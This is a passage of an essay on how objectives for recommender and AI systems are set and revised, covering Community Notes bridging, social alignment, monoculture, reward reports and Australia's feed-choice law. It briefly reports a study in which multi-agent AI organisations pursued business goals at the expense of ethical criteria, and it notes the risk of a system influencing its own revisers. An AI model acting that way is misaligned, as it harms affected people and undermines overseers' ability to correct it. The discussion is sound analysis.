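Raters can also exploit the formula. Suppose 20 members of the larger camp spend a few weeks copying the smaller camp's ratings, so that the algorithm gives them a viewpoint of −1, and then rate Note A as helpful. The smaller camp now appears to have 40 members, half of whom like the note. The note's iₙ rises to 0.45, and the platform shows it. Goyal and colleagues also criticise the algorithm for giving every rater equal influence over its estimate of quality after accounting for ideology. They propose a version meant to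 need fewer ratings and resist manipulation better.

One advantage of Community Notes as a test of the directional claim is that X changed the rule for everybody, replacing a form of majority rule with bridging in March 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that polarisation fell. If people became less partisan in their ratings because partisan ratings no longer got notes published, their behaviour moved towards what the new objective rewarded.

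The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. The new algorithm was introduced as part of an expansion of the programme, so the change in ratings might have had more than one cause. Raters also saw a banner about the new rule, so they may have changed their tactics without changing their opinions. New participants have a particular reason to do this, because they can write notes only after they have helped five notes reach a final status of helpful or not helpful. They may therefore benefit from guessing what others will accept.

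Evidence on the notes themselves is mixed. *Community Notes* cites research suggesting that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. But it points out that bridging does not correct biases of omission. If both camps believe the same falsehood, nobody may write a note about it, and if only one camp accepts a correction, it stays hidden. A public comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), which reviews the company's decisions on content, found that notes on X often appear too slowly. In November 2025, after similar criticism, X began testing a new way of scoring notes.

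Bridging is less paternalistic than a list of approved attitudes, but it still favours one kind of politics. In a country where both main parties accepted an injustice, a bridging algorithm would tend to promote posts by people who accepted it and demote posts by people campaigning against it.

### Letting the people affected decide

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that "human-in-the-loop" supervision works when everybody shares the goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot and everyone on board wants to land safely. When a system affects millions of people with conflicting interests, he argues that human supervision also needs a social contract, in which society agrees on how to balance different values and on who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens.

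For example, software for driverless cars can protect passengers at some extra risk to pedestrians. A car company has a reason to favour passengers because they are its customers. Society already makes similar trade-offs when it sets speed limits, accepting road deaths that a ban on cars would prevent. But a speed limit is a single public number, while a car's trade-off may depend on thousands of design choices. Rahwan therefore wants methods for turning public expectations into something engineers can use, and for checking whether systems comply.

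He and his colleagues built an online survey about moral dilemmas for driverless cars, and had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. This shows that many people will answer such questions, but it does not give a car company a mandate, because the people who chose to take part may differ from everyone else on the road.

Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain in *Aligned with Whom* why a company's good intentions may not be enough. A system has "direct alignment" if it pursues its operator's goals, and "social alignment" if it also takes account of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark's recommender maximises engagement and increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed by this, the system has failed at direct alignment because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, it has failed at social alignment because he is getting what he wants at other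 people's expense.

The software and its effects are the same in both cases. Better engineering would help the first Mark, but the second needs a reason to change, such as a law, a fine or pressure from customers. This distinction also makes the dispute over objectives and owners more precise, because we cannot tell from a harmful result alone which Mark is in charge.

Asking society what it wants may not produce a consistent answer, a problem Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose users can have a chronological feed, a bridging feed or an engagement feed. A third of them prefer the feeds in that order, a third rank bridging first, engagement second and chronological last, and a third rank engagement first, chronological second and bridging last. Two thirds then prefer chronological to bridging, two thirds prefer bridging to engagement, and two thirds prefer engagement to chronological.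 Whichever feed the platform adopts, a majority would prefer another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, no voting method can rank them consistently and also meet a few basic conditions of fairness. Adding up everyone's benefit instead still leaves a choice to make. If one feed gives three groups benefits of 9, 9 and 1, and another gives each group 5, the first has the higher total but the second is better for the worst-off group.

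Korinek and Balwit conclude that a system should follow the rankings that nearly everybody agrees on, such as the view that saving lives is good, and that politics has to settle the rest. Rights are a common way to record such limited agreement. They warn against relying on a benevolent designer, because one who misjudged what society wanted, or failed to notice that it had changed, would become a dictator. The approach offers little guidance on the hardest questions, since people disagree about those by definition. Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less, so a platform with users in 100 countries would have few shared instructions to follow.

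Performative target shift also makes users' approval harder to interpret. Suppose 60% of a platform's users approve of engagement ranking after ten years of using it. Some may approve because the feed shaped their tastes, and people who hated it may have left. The platform could also ask new users, former users and people who never joined, but even they live in a society it has influenced. Rahwan accepts that values and technology change together, and gives the example of smartphones altering what people expect of privacy.

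Public participation has a better claim to legitimacy than a designer's list of values, but it is slow, and a majority may choose something that harms a minority. It can also reduce engagement, and the company bears that loss while most of the benefit goes to other people. For this reason, Korinek and Balwit expect social alignment to require rules from outside the company.

### Avoiding a single objective

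Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of the borrowers who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, only one such borrower in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If the banks all use the same credit score, they all reject the same 10%. Even if the shared score halves the error rate, all three banks reject 5% of good borrowers, 50 times as many as when their mistakes were independent.

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. They called this shared reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Variety also helps people find out what an objective does, since they can compare places that use it with places that don't.

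In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) extend this concern to the whole direction of AI research. They argue that leading companies want autonomous systems that match or surpass people, and that this concentrates money and decisions in a few hands. They compare the capital behind GPT-3 per employee with Soviet investment per employee of the state planning agency in 1975, and find the two roughly equal. They would rather fund many approaches that help people cooperate, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy.

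More recent proposals apply pluralism inside a system. Großmann cites a 2025 argument by Dai and Xiao that designers can manage conflicting objectives together without reducing them to one. A feed might set separate limits on hostility, false claims and late-night use, or it might let each user choose how much weight to give different values, an approach researchers have already tested. Letting users choose is the least paternalistic version, but it doesn't help people outside the platform who are affected by the results.

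Different companies may still pursue similar objectives. Platforms that earn money from advertising have similar reasons to rank by engagement, so they might all make the same mistakes. Competition still reduces each company's performative power, because users can switch to another platform. But if users sort themselves into feeds that suit their opinions, they may lose a common source of news.

Different systems can also interact badly. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations from several AI agents trained to follow written ethical principles. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. This is a reason to test the group as well as its members, although the study did not show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

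Pluralism also costs money. One shared credit score is cheaper to build and check than three, and a small bank may not be able to afford its own. A regulator could limit how much of a market relies on one model, but some of the permitted models would then be less accurate than the best one.

### Keeping objectives open to revision

If nobody can choose the right objective in advance, designers can make it easier to discover and correct a wrong one. In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed "reward reports" for systems that learn from their own effects. A reward report records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective and how they will judge the results. Its authors update it whenever the system changes.

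In such a report, the video service whose ranking moved from a forecast of 20 minutes to 22 might state that it expected more accurate forecasts, did not intend to make viewers more alike, and would check after three months how varied their viewing was. If variety then fell, the company could not easily claim it had planned this. The report would also help outsiders tell a change of objective from a change of owner, which they can't do for Twitter's sale to Musk.

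Designers need more than documentation to know which effects to look for. Matias and Wright describe an impact assessment as identifying an algorithm's effects, judging them, deciding who is responsible and choosing a response. Among the several common patterns they name is "herding", in which an algorithm promotes what is already popular. Herding can do harm or good, for instance by spreading stolen photographs or a protest movement, so an assessor has to look at what the algorithm amplifies.

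The effect of a correction is also hard to predict. After Instagram restricted searches for content promoting self-harm and eating disorders in 2012, people who promoted that content adapted and became more popular. Matias and Wright argue that researchers cannot yet reliably predict how people and adaptive algorithms will respond to each other, so an assessment made before launch needs follow-up. Openness can help outsiders evaluate a system. X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and ratings, so outsiders were able to measure how slowly notes appear.

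*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes building revision into the system through a separate layer that can question an objective before the rest of the system optimises it. The layer would have to state how far ahead it counts consequences, whose interests it counts and which losses cannot be undone. Chang criticises engagement ranking because its time horizon is too short and it ignores the interests of people who do not use the platform. The paper presents a framework and leaves empirical tests to later work.

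Chang also addresses the risk that a system will influence the people who revise it, which is a weakness in any plan that relies on revision. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him ask for release. A platform could similarly require a public review before anyone weakened its protections for teenagers, even if users had come to want fewer. But people sometimes improve their values, and a rule that was too hard to change would lock in the mistakes of whoever wrote it.

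Companies would lose less by recording an objective than by giving up engagement. They may still resist, since published weights could help spammers and competitors, and a written record could help someone who sues them. The larger risk is that the record becomes another proxy. If regulators reward companies for completing assessments, companies may hire people to complete them and leave their rankings unchanged.

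### Who sets objectives now?

Companies currently set most objectives themselves, and some publish the principles they use. Anthropic, for example, has published a constitution for its model Claude that puts safety and human oversight ahead of helpfulness. According to Großmann, the agents in Shen and colleagues' study came from models trained to follow this constitution.

Publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them, but the company still decides which criticisms to accept. A rule about human oversight also leaves open who oversees the model. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, a model could obey its operator perfectly and still harm everybody else.

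The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms run their recommenders, but does not specify what they should maximise. Platforms must explain the main factors that determine their recommendations. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. They must also assess whether their recommenders create serious risks, for example to elections, public health or children, and take steps to reduce those risks. A company can keep ranking by engagement if it deals with the risks it finds.

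Australia has gone further in giving users control over what they see first. The government published a draft law on 8 September 2026, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026) describes the plan. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users that they can choose their default feed, either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. The choice would be for people over 16, because Australia already restricts social media for younger users.

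In October the minister responsible reduced her own powers under the bill, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026). Parliament passed it on 25 November (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). Users do not have the new choice yet. The wider law has a 12-month transition, and detailed rules will specify which services must offer the choice and how their controls work (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026). A company that breaches the law's duty of care could face a penalty of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

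Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the choice answers the charge of paternalism, because Australians would decide for themselves instead of leaving it to somebody in the United States. American officials objected in September that the law might lead to mandatory chronological feeds, or to recommendations that users would have to request. Australia's opposition argued that the penalties could encourage platforms to restrict lawful speech.

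Other critics thought the plan was too weak. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred algorithmic recommendations to be off by default, with users able to opt in. That would probably affect many more people, since users often keep the default setting. It would also cost platforms more and be more paternalistic, because the government would choose the default for everyone who ignored the notification.

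### Can an opt-out undo effects that persist?

A platform can offer a Following tab without making it the default, so users return to its recommendations every time they open the app. The Australian rule is meant to make a user's choice of feed last, which gives it a better chance of changing what people read.

But a lasting choice may come too late for existing users. On X, people who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change their views, probably because they kept following accounts they had found through it. Australia's alternative feed takes its posts from the accounts a user follows, so it would still show posts from accounts found that way.

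Suppose someone follows 60friends who each post once a day, and 40 accounts the algorithm recommended, which each post six times a day. After she opts out, her friends supply 60 posts a day and the recommended accounts supply 240. Even if the platform shows every post in chronological order, 80% of her feed still comes from the recommended accounts. GeekRadar notes that the government's description also leaves platforms free to decide how they order these posts, so a platform could rank them by predicted engagement unless the detailed rules forbid it.

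Opting out should work better for new users, who have not yet built a list of accounts to follow with the algorithm's help. Platforms could record which accounts existing users followed after a recommendation and offer to remove them all at once. That would remove the accounts but not the opinions a user had formed by reading them. She might choose to follow the same accounts again, and it is hard to say that the platform should stop her.

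Individual choices also do little to change what other people write. A politician whose readers mostly keep the algorithm has the same reason to post in anger, and her posts still reach followers who have switched to a chronological feed. People who have never joined the platform cannot opt out, though they may vote in an election it influences. An opt-out gives users more control over their own feeds, but writers' incentives would change only if many people opted out or the platform changed its default ranking.

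Platforms could use the 12-month transition to measure some of this by sending the notification to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with users who had not yet received it. Regulators would learn how many people opt out when asked, and whether new users' feeds and opinions develop differently from those of users who have followed recommendations for years. Testing whether writers adapt would still require comparing whole communities.
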